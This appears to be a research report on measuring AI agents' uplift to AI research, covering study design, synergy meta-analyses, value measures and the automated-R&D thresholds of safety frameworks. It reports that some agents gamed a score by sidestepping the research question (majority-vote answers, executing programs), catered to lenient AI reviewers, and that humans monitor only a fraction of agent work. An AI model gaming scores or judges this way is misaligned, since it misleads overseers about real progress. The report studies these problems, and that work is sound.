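| Human hours counted | Per accepted project, without agents | Per accepted project, with agents | Reduction |
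|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's | 53.3 | 13.3 | 4.0-fold |
| Plus the reviewer's | 58.7 | 24.0 | 2.4-fold |
| Plus the test authors' | 58.7 | 28.0 | 2.1-fold |

The reviewer's load grows from 4 hours a week to 32 because eight projects now arrive instead of one. Agents have moved part of the work from the researcher to the reviewer, and a study that measures only the researcher's time would count that work as time saved.

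A narrow boundary can also hide time savings. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and worked on improving its systems instead. A study of research teams would probably leave out the people whose time this freed.

### What OpenAI's figures can show

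OpenAI's measurements mostly avoid the boundary problem by treating the entire research organisation as one team. By mid-August 2026, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to an article in the Russian technology press, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

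If people watched one agent at a time for their whole working day, they could follow at most 32% of the agents' running time in August (1 ÷ 3.1), and at most 18% at the October level. The actual share is lower because they also have meetings and work of their own. Nobody watches most of what the agents do, so people must judge it afterwards or rely on automatic monitors.

The ratio measures how long agents worked, so it can't show how much research they produced. An hour of work that somebody threw away counts the same as an hour that led to a finding. An agent may also accomplish much more or much less in an hour than a person would, depending on the task. One human workday plus 3.1 agent-workdays therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has four times as much research labour. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and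 that computing power also limits progress.

An average over the organisation also hides how unevenly people use agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. In its September account, OpenAI counted the most agents each person ran at once each day, including subagents launched by other agents. If the October figures use the same method, someone whose single agent briefly launched three subagents counts the same as someone who oversaw four agents on separate projects all day. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

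The intervention figures are more useful for deciding who deserves credit for a result. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so it would be a mistake to credit the agents alone for these successes. But the figure does not show that the agents would have failed without help, and it counts a task with one short correction the same as a task where a researcher had to step in five times. It also leaves out how long the interventions took, which we would need to know to calculate human hours per result.

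OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 looks at tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate estimated by a classifier rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. People chose which tasks to hand over, and the mix may have changed as the agents improved, which could explain part of the rise. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Some of that correction may come after the session that the classifier judged.

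### Person alone, agents alone, and both together

To separate the overseer's contribution from the agents', a study needs three arms: people working alone, agents working alone, and the team. Let *H*, *A* and *T* be their respective results. The gain from the agents is *T* − *H*, which an ordinary uplift study measures, and the gain from the overseer is *T* − *A*. Researchers call the gain *T* − *H* "augmentation", and they use "synergy" only if the team beats both people alone and agents alone.

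Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give a clear example from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. The same kind of AI advice, with the same accuracy, helped people with different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Gain from the AI | Gain from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
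| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

For the hotel reviews, researchers who left out the AI-alone arm would have found a 14-point gain over the person alone and recommended the combination, although the AI did better without the person. The gain over the person alone always differs from the gain over the AI alone by *A* − *H*, the gap between the AI's and the person's solo performance. We therefore cannot learn what the overseer contributes from an uplift study unless somebody also runs the agents without one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

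A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 compared people and AI working together with each working alone. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly describe people taking advice from AI, which is quite different from overseeing a project.

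Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Over 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse by 0.35 than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to how agent-plus-overseer teams work. This finding is exploratory, though, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the agents may remain.

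These averages may understate what a practised overseer can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. An overseer who sees which projects pass review gets similar feedback, though it may take weeks to arrive.

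The two gains also cannot serve as shares of the credit. In the earlier example, the researcher's team gets three projects a week past review, and the researcher alone gets 0.75. If the agents alone would get one past review, the gain from the agents is 2.25 projects and the gain from the overseer is 2. These add up to 4.25, more than the team's entire output. Each gain measures what would be lost by removing one side, so a company needs the overseer's gain when it considers cutting supervision and the agents' gain when it considers cutting agents.

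"Agents alone" needs a careful definition, since somebody has to set the goal and judge the result. In the fairest version, the agents get the same brief, starting code and budget as the team but have no contact with people during the work, and the same final reviewers judge all the projects without knowing which had an overseer. "Person alone" is harder to define. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that one side can do only with the other's help, because it covered only tasks for which researchers had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A project that needs hundreds of agents for a week is probably one of the omitted tasks, so *H* may not exist for it.

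## What outcome to measure when the work itself changes

Even before agents could run whole projects, people used AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done, so a study has no human completion time to compare it with. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers what share of their work with Claude nobody would have done if Claude hadn't, and the average answer was 27%. The figure is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points. Staff gave examples such as interactive data dashboards, documentation, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The share is probably higher now that agents can do more without help.

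Suppose agents finish a project with two hours of a researcher's attention, and the researcher would have needed 400 hours to do it alone but never planned to. The agents freed none of the researcher's time, so the 398-hour difference is not time saved. We can still infer a range for the project's value. The researcher presumably thought it was worth at least two hours of their ordinary work, since they gave up two hours for it. It was worth less than 400 hours, since they would have turned it down at that length. To narrow the range, we need to know what the result was worth, which records of working time don't show.

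The range has an upper end only if cost was the reason nobody did the project. Mathematicians had wanted a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for decades and had failed to find one, so the lack of a solution was not evidence of whether one was worth having.

### Three kinds of uplift

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), which METR published in May, models how people change their work when AI makes some of it faster. In the model, a person has *T* hours to divide among several kinds of task. Each task of kind *j* takes *t*ⱼ hours, and the person chooses how many of each kind to do, *x*ⱼ, to maximize total value, *u*(*x*). The value could be profit, the number of papers or anything else the person wants more of.

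AI reduces the hours per task from *t*⁰ to *t*¹, and the person responds by changing the mix of tasks from *x*⁰ to *x*¹. Adding up over all kinds of task, we get three measures of uplift:

- uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*⁰ ÷ Σ *t*¹*x*⁰
- uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*⁰*x*¹ ÷ Σ *t*¹*x*¹
- uplift in value = *u*(*x*¹) ÷ *u*(*x*⁰)

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster the person could complete their old workload with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present workload would take without AI. The present workload includes everything they now choose to do, whether or not they use AI for it.

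Suppose a researcher spends a 36-hour week reading papers and running experiments. Agents make the experiments nine times faster but do not speed up the reading.

| Task | Hours each, without agents | Hours each, with agents | Number per week, without agents | Number per week, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a paper | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Running an experiment | 9 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose the value of a week is √(papers × experiments), so that neither reading nor experiments are worth anything without the other. Then it is always best to spend half the week on each.

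- The old workload took 36 hours and would take 18 + 2 = 20 with agents, so uplift on old tasks is 36/20 = 1.8.
- The new workload takes 36 hours and would take 18 + 162 = 180 without agents, so uplift on new tasks is 180/36 = 5.
- The value of a week rises from √(18 × 2) = 6 to √(18 × 18) = 18, so uplift in value is 3.

Under the model's assumptions the three always come out in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

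The example shows why. With agents, the old workload takes 20 of the 36 hours, so the researcher could do 1.8 times as much of everything and get 1.8 times the value. They will do that unless they find something better, so value must rise at least 1.8-fold. Without agents, the new workload would take five times the available hours, so the researcher could have done only a fifth of everything in it, for a value of 18/5 = 3.6. They chose a different mix, worth 6, so the new week can be worth at most five times the old one.

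The measures differ only because the mix of tasks changes. If every experiment required reading nine papers, the researcher would do 32.4 papers and 3.6 experiments with agents, and all three measures would equal 1.8. The gap also grows with the speed-up. In an example from METR about documents and code changes, doubling the speed of code changes gives 1.33 for old tasks and 1.5 for new ones. If code changes initially take five times as long as documents and AI makes the two equally fast, the measures are 1.67 for old tasks, 3 for new ones and 2.24 for value.

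The ordering rests on two assumptions. One is that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. Research may not work like this, since researchers usually learn less from the hundredth variation on an experiment than from the tenth. The other is that people choose the best mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People with that belief may do more of the tasks where AI slows them down, and uplift on new tasks can then fall below uplift on old ones. METR adds that people sometimes spend time on a tool now because they expect to be faster with it later.

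The model also has only one scarce resource, a person's time. Experiments that agents run need computing power as well, and a researcher who goes from two experiments a week to 18 may leave fewer chips for colleagues. The company's gain would then be smaller than the researcher's.

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem with prices. Their result depends on whether they price last year's shopping basket (the Laspeyres index) or this year's (the Paasche index), because shoppers buy more of the goods that become cheaper. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two, provided that people would keep buying the same proportions of everything as they grew richer. Cunningham and Whitfill apply his result with hours in place of prices. Uplift on old tasks is then the reciprocal of the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks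 is the reciprocal of the Paasche index.

### Cadillac tasks

The two time measures differ most when people take up tasks they never did before. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to an invention that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota without changing the Toyota's price. Someone who switches from a Toyota to a Cadillac gains something, but less than the old price difference, because they preferred the Toyota at the old prices. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has reduced the time it takes.

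Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day getting ChatGPT to write literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He then seems to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he thinks his real gain is much smaller because he would not have spent those eight hours on reviews. Either he or Whitfill also started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The apps would have taken months before, and he had built almost none, which suggests he didn't value them much relative to the effort.

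Uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain by an amount that depends on how many of the tasks a person would do at each intermediate time per task. Suppose someone builds no apps when each takes 100 hours, still builds none at three hours, and builds ten at one hour. Multiplying the hours saved per app by the number of apps gives a saving of 99 × 10 = 990 hours. But this person gained nothing from the fall from 100 hours to three, because they still built no apps, so the gain is at most 2 × 10 = 20 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill show that with tasks like this the overstatement has no upper limit.

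A company that knows only how much its staff use agents today therefore cannot calculate what it has gained. Cunningham gives a formula for the simplest case, in which AI makes tasks that used to take a share *s* of someone's time *β* times faster:

output gain = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *β*^(*ε* − 1))^(1/(*ε* − 1)) − 1

Here *ε* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the faster tasks and the rest can replace each other. With a fivefold speed-up on a tenth of the person's time, the gain is 8.7% if the tasks must stay in fixed proportion (*ε* = 0), about 17.5% if the person keeps spending a tenth of their time on the faster tasks (*ε* close to 1), and 40% if the tasks replace each other fairly easily (*ε* = 2). If the tenth is measured after the person has AI, the figures for *ε* = 0 and *ε* = 2 swap. A company that recorded the share before and after could work out *ε* and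 hence the gain. But Cunningham doubts that a single *ε* holds over very large falls in cost, and agents that run whole projects cause falls that large.

### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

METR's study of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff shows how such an overstatement arises. For each day, METR divided the time an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in the transcripts by the time the staff member spent on it. An AI model estimated the engineer's time from a summary of each session and was instructed to leave out failed attempts and work that only agents make necessary. The seven people's time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

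This measures uplift on new tasks for the part of the day people spent with Claude Code. METR calls it a "soft upper bound" on the real gain in productivity, mainly because of Cadillac tasks. One staff member reviewed eight of their own code changes and said they would not have made 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The people in the study also specialised in their tasks and would have been faster than a general engineer. Most of them coded for only part of the day. If AI speeds up four hours of coding by a factor of 4 but doesn't speed up four hours of meetings, the uplift for the whole day is a factor of 2.5.

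The bound is uncertain partly because the estimate behind it is. METR checked the AI model's estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and usually higher. Staff who estimated their own savings for a few days all gave lower figures. The largest factor for a single session was 196, for an evaluation of 23 software tools that the staff member had started with two messages. The bound could also be too low, since someone who gained even more from AI outside coding could have a total factor above their coding factor, though METR thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

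Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. When asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, respondents gave a median answer of 3x. METR also asked three questions about value, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves without AI would be needed to replace them. The median answers to these ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

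The difference is in the direction the model predicts, and METR gives an example of how it can arise. If someone now spends a tenth of their week on a task that would take 30 times as long without AI, their speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, however little the task is worth. METR had expected a larger difference than it found. People may be moving into low-value work less than METR thought, or they may be unable to separate speed from value, so that their impression of speed raises their answers about value.

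The survey's figures are weak evidence about actual productivity. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong views on AI. Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers but did not. Of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, METR could see public work from two, and was confident both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. The survey's contribution is the wording of its questions, which an AI developer could put to its own researchers or, as METR recommends, to their managers.

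### How to value a research result

All of this assumes that the person already knows the value of a piece of work. In research, it is often unclear for months whether a result was worth having, and when agents do the work, the person who set the goal may not have seen it in progress. The usual options for measuring value in a study are a score on a fixed test, expert judgement, and whether the company later uses the result.

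A fixed test is easy to run and gives the same result every time. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that Anthropic chose the weak-supervision problem for its nine agents because it has a single, objective measure of success. The agents' fourfold lead over the human researchers came from chat tasks, and the size of such a lead depends on the test. On new kinds of task, the agents' best method closed 94% of the performance gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method closed 75% in mathematics and made coding results worse.

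Some agents raised the score in ways that had nothing to do with the research question. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, which left the weak supervisor with no role. Another, whose model had to predict whether a program worked, found that it could run the program instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these cases, but a study that measured only the score would have counted them as progress.

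Even honest agents will overstate their results if they try enough ideas and report the best one. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and the test measures each with a random error of typically two points. The best of them will appear about five points better than it is. In an Anthropic study, Claude agents submitted more than 150 attempts at making a small model less deceptive. On average over several runs, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, against 20% for methods that six experienced researchers proposed. That difference is too large for luck to explain, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the 85% is the agents' result after many tries and the 20% is an average over the researchers' proposals. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that automatically improve an agent's setup. One of them made strong gains on the tasks it had practised on, but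 its gains on new tasks were weak or negative.

The score can also rise without any cheating or luck while the result becomes useless. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used agents at Amazon to sort millions of books into nested groups, scored by how similar the books in a group were. The agent improved the score by making groups smaller, until many at the deepest level held a single book, which made them perfectly uniform but useless for browsing. The team then restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Over 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no run met the targets for similarity, genre consistency and group size together. The similarity score still ended at 2.1 times that of the hand-tuned version, so an uplift study that used it as the outcome would have reported a doubling. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research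 Agents* (2026) adds that an average can improve when a change helps most cases but ruins one that matters, and recommends judging results on each part separately.

Experts can notice such things without a rule written in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader objected that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The same work would have scored highly on a count of completed experiments.

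Grading by authors is slow, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Blind review avoids that bias but is noisy. When two committees at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round. Agents can exploit this noise because they can easily produce many papers. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will get in, and a developer can then publicise that one without mentioning the other 19.

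Agents can also tailor their writing to the judge. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. They mostly answered serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. If a study let agents consult a copy of the judge that would grade them, the judge's grade would become another score for them to optimise.

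Grades also cannot measure uplift directly, because a paper with a 4 is not worth twice as much as a paper with a 2. For cases where only the ranking of outcomes is meaningful, Cunningham and Whitfill's model defines uplift by how many more hours the person would have needed, working the old way, to produce the same value. A study could therefore ask expert graders how many weeks of their own work they would give up to have the result. The answers would be rough, but researchers could add and divide them.

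Later adoption is harder to game, because a method has to work in the model a company releases. By that standard, the agents' method for weak supervision would have scored low, since it gave no significant improvement on Anthropic's production model. To measure the size of adopted improvements, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. If a score that needed 100 units of computing power last year needs 50 now, efficiency has doubled, regardless of who found the improvements.

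That last feature makes the measure fair to both agents and people, but it means nobody can tell which of many combined changes came from agents. Adoption also takes months, and the measure leaves out experiments that show an idea doesn't work, even though those results may save others a large training run. It suits capabilities research better than safety research, which Chan and colleagues note is harder to measure.

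Agents can still influence adoption, because a company usually decides whether to adopt a method based on tests and a written summary, and the agents that developed the method may produce both. Performance at a given amount of computing power is also a benchmark score, and Chan and colleagues warn that test questions can leak into training data and that models soon reach the top of a test's scale. A study that measures adoption as its outcome would have to keep the agents away from the final tests and then wait long enough for people to find out whether the method works in practice.

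## The comparison with the same team without AI

In METR's 2025 trial, "without AI" meant doing one short task in a way the programmers had practised for years. A research team that has run agents for a year cannot simply go back to how it worked before. It has taken on projects it could not manage without them, it depends on code none of its members wrote, and it may have hired fewer people because agents were doing the work.

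"Without AI" can mean at least three things for such a team, and a study could also compare today's agents with older ones. Suppose that ten researchers and their agents finish 24 equally valuable projects a quarter.

| Alternative | Projects a quarter | Uplift from today's agents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents removed tomorrow | 6 | 4.0 | How much does the team depend on its agents? |
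| Agents removed, with six months to readjust | 10 | 2.4 | What would these people lose by giving up agents for good? |
| Agents never adopted, so the company hired six more people and chose other projects | 15 | 1.6 | How much has AI sped up the company's research? |
| Last year's agents | 18 | 1.3 | What did a year of better AI add? |

The uplift ranges from 1.3 to 4, although the team and its agents are the same in every row.

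Removing agents overnight makes people slower than they were before agents existed. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and one employee said they had last written code themselves about five months earlier. If Anthropic switched Claude off tomorrow, that person would be out of practice and working in a code base that Claude had largely written. A company planning for an outage needs to know how much slower its staff would be. But a trial that bans AI on randomly chosen tasks puts people in much the same position, so its estimate of the tool's benefit includes the slowdown from lost practice.

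Given time to adjust to working without agents, people relearn old skills and drop the projects that only made sense with agents. For the researcher in the earlier example who reads papers and runs experiments, the uplift is 5 on the first morning without agents, when the researcher is still following the old plan, and 3 once the researcher has switched back to a mix of work that suits working alone.

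If the tools had never existed, the company would also have spent its money differently. It would have hired more people, bought other equipment and probably started other research. Its rivals would have had no agents either, so it would have had fewer published results to build on, and nobody can observe how it would have done under those conditions.

Last year's AI is the easiest alternative to test, since developers can usually still run their old models. Researchers have to specify whether they mean the old model inside today's software or last year's whole set-up. They could also repeat the comparison every year and multiply the results, so three years of 1.3-fold gains would make about a 2.2-fold gain. In each year, the team with older AI could attempt most of the work that the team with newer AI does. But errors multiply too, so if each estimate is 10% too high, the product is 33%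 too high.

Survey questions rarely specify what working without AI means. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without access to any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic restricted the question to projects that people would have worked on regardless of AI access, which excludes work that only agents make worthwhile. But respondents could have imagined either losing access that afternoon or never having had AI in their careers. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered such subtleties.

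### The argument against a no-AI arm

One can argue that a group without AI no longer makes an informative comparison arm at all. The argument has three premises:

1. The comparison arm must be able to attempt the same work.
2. For many projects that agents run, the same team without AI could not attempt the work, or would not.
3. No manager is choosing between agents and nothing.

Studies of completion time require both groups to attempt the same work. If some projects without AI never finish, the group has no average completion time, but a study can still report a median if more than half the projects finish. For example, if 12 of 20 projects without AI finish within a 12-week trial, the median falls within those 12 weeks, however long the other eight would have taken.

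Other outcomes don't require both arms to do the same work. A trial could give each team three months and a broad goal, such as making a model cheaper to train, and measure how far each one gets. Teams without agents would choose different projects, but the comparison would still be fair because the comparison arm only has to be able to produce the outcome. The researchers running the trial would have to put a value on different pieces of work, which is difficult.

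Whether a team without AI could do the work depends on how much of it we consider. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. At 250 working days a year, that is about a day and a quarter per fix. A person could do any one of them, so an experimenter could randomize single fixes and get a meaningful estimate of how long each takes without AI. Multiplying that time by 800 gives an estimate for the whole project, but nobody would have started that project without AI.

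Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from another company in *When AI Builds AI*. At a July 2025 workshop, an employee of an AI developer described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments (simulated tasks for teaching a model), far more than he could have made by himself, though he could presumably have made a few. In both cases, the missing comparison is for the whole project, and it is missing mostly because of cost. That supports the premise that teams would not have done such projects without AI better than the premise that they could not have. Neither premise applies to all work, since Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that most of their work with Claude would have happened anyway.

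Managers usually choose between agents and more staff, more computing power or older models, rather than between agents and nothing. The companies represented at the workshop already used their best models for research, often before releasing them. Even when OpenAI restricted work with its most capable model in August 2026, much of the computing power went to its other models. There are exceptions. For example, some teams have code too sensitive to show to any AI system, and for their managers the right comparison is the same people without AI.

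The argument gives good reasons not to base a budget on a no-AI arm, and it shows why such an arm is hard to run for whole projects. But its last premise is about decisions, and people also want to know things that don't affect any manager's decision.

### Why the question survives

A world without AI is still the right comparison for measuring how much AI has sped up progress. Toner and colleagues describe observers who see AI tools as no more remarkable than programming languages that spare people from writing machine code. Nobody now chooses between programming languages and machine code, but it still makes sense to ask how much programming languages sped up computing. The answer would be a fact about the past, even if nobody could act on it.

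The other comparisons can't replace this one. A comparison with last year's agents leaves out what those agents already contributed, which is part of any feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. A comparison with the staff that the same money would pay for gives the value of agents to a budget holder, but it gives their effect on progress only if the company would have hired those people. Suppose the money spent on agents would pay for 20 researchers, but the company could have found only six suitable ones. The speed-up from AI is then the gain over the same company with six more researchers.

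No experiment can show what would have happened in a world without AI, so researchers have to infer it. They can extend the trend from before AI was useful, or they can measure how much AI speeds up individual people and estimate the effect on overall progress. The first method has the same weakness as comparing a company's output before and after it adopted AI. The second requires knowing what people would do without AI, which surveys leave vague. Both methods estimate the right quantity, but their estimates can be badly wrong.

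### Which alternative the safety thresholds use

AI developers have had to choose an alternative to compare AI with in their safety policies, which define capability levels that call for stricter precautions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has a threshold for automated research that a model can reach in two ways.

One test is whether AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. This compares AI with the company's present staff, not with the same team without AI.

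The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic would have to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, and that the trend would lead to even more acceleration if it continued.

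Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if three times more computing power and three times better algorithms make a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. This is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

Using two baselines affects the result when progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best sustained rate before AI helped was a ninefold gain a year, but good ideas have since become harder to find and the gain without AI would now be threefold. If AI keeps the gain at ninefold, the company makes two years of progress in one compared with the same team without AI (3 × 3 = 9), but it only matches its best rate before AI, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic revised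 the text in July partly to settle this case, arguing that the pace might stay constant instead of accelerating if other factors kept offsetting AI's contribution.

That is a reasonable choice for an alarm meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic could truthfully report that it had not reached the threshold while its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anyone who reads the threshold as a measure of uplift will underestimate AI's contribution in such a period.

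Version 3.0, from February 2026, used a simpler baseline and referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its changelog that some readers had taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress in aggregate capabilities.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other alternatives in their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either an agent better than human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Researchers in 2024 already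 had chatbots and coding assistants, so this is a comparison with older AI. One advantage of using a fixed past year is that records exist for it. But a company that had since bought far more computing power might move faster than in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 separates acceleration from automation. Its acceleration level applies when the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". Its automation level instead compares AI with a human team, and applies when AI can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

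### What Anthropic found against its thresholds

Anthropic has relied heavily on surveys of its staff to judge whether a model could replace them. For its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company concluded that none of them thought it could.

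METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with this evidence. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw none would give the same answer. Anthropic's title for the survey named the safety level at stake, and a label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic went back to the five people who had first chosen something other than "unlikely" to clarify their answers. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR notes that Anthropic counted this as a negative answer.

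METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research with Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated science. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "under 1%". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but allowed it without redactions.

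The most important objection concerns the comparison. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace a person, but METR argued that AI might greatly accelerate progress without replacing everyone. If agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, few researchers would say that AI could replace them, but research might still move much faster.

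In April 2026, Anthropic addressed both possibilities in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how it tested the model. It surveyed 18 people this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its software. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would have lowered these numbers but didn't hold one, which avoids the bias METR had warned about.

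To look for acceleration, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break. By this measure, Anthropic's progress may well have doubled in speed. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely and there are only a few leading models to fit the lines to.

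Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused a twofold acceleration, and gave four reasons:

- It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, since the details are secret. It also depends on people's judgement of how much AI helped them, which METR's 2025 trial showed can be badly wrong.
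- The slope covers the period before Mythos Preview existed, so any contribution from AI came from earlier models. This is correct, but it means that evidence about a model's own contribution arrives only with its successors.
- Staff estimated their productivity at about four times what it would be with no AI assistance, and Anthropic calculated that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If some respondents imagined losing AI overnight, the fourfold figure is too high and this reason becomes stronger.
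- In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a person's plan. As Anthropic acknowledges, it followed up only positive claims. It could therefore have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

Together these make a doubling due to AI unlikely. The calculation from staff productivity is probably the strongest evidence, because its conclusion would hold even if the survey had a large error. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

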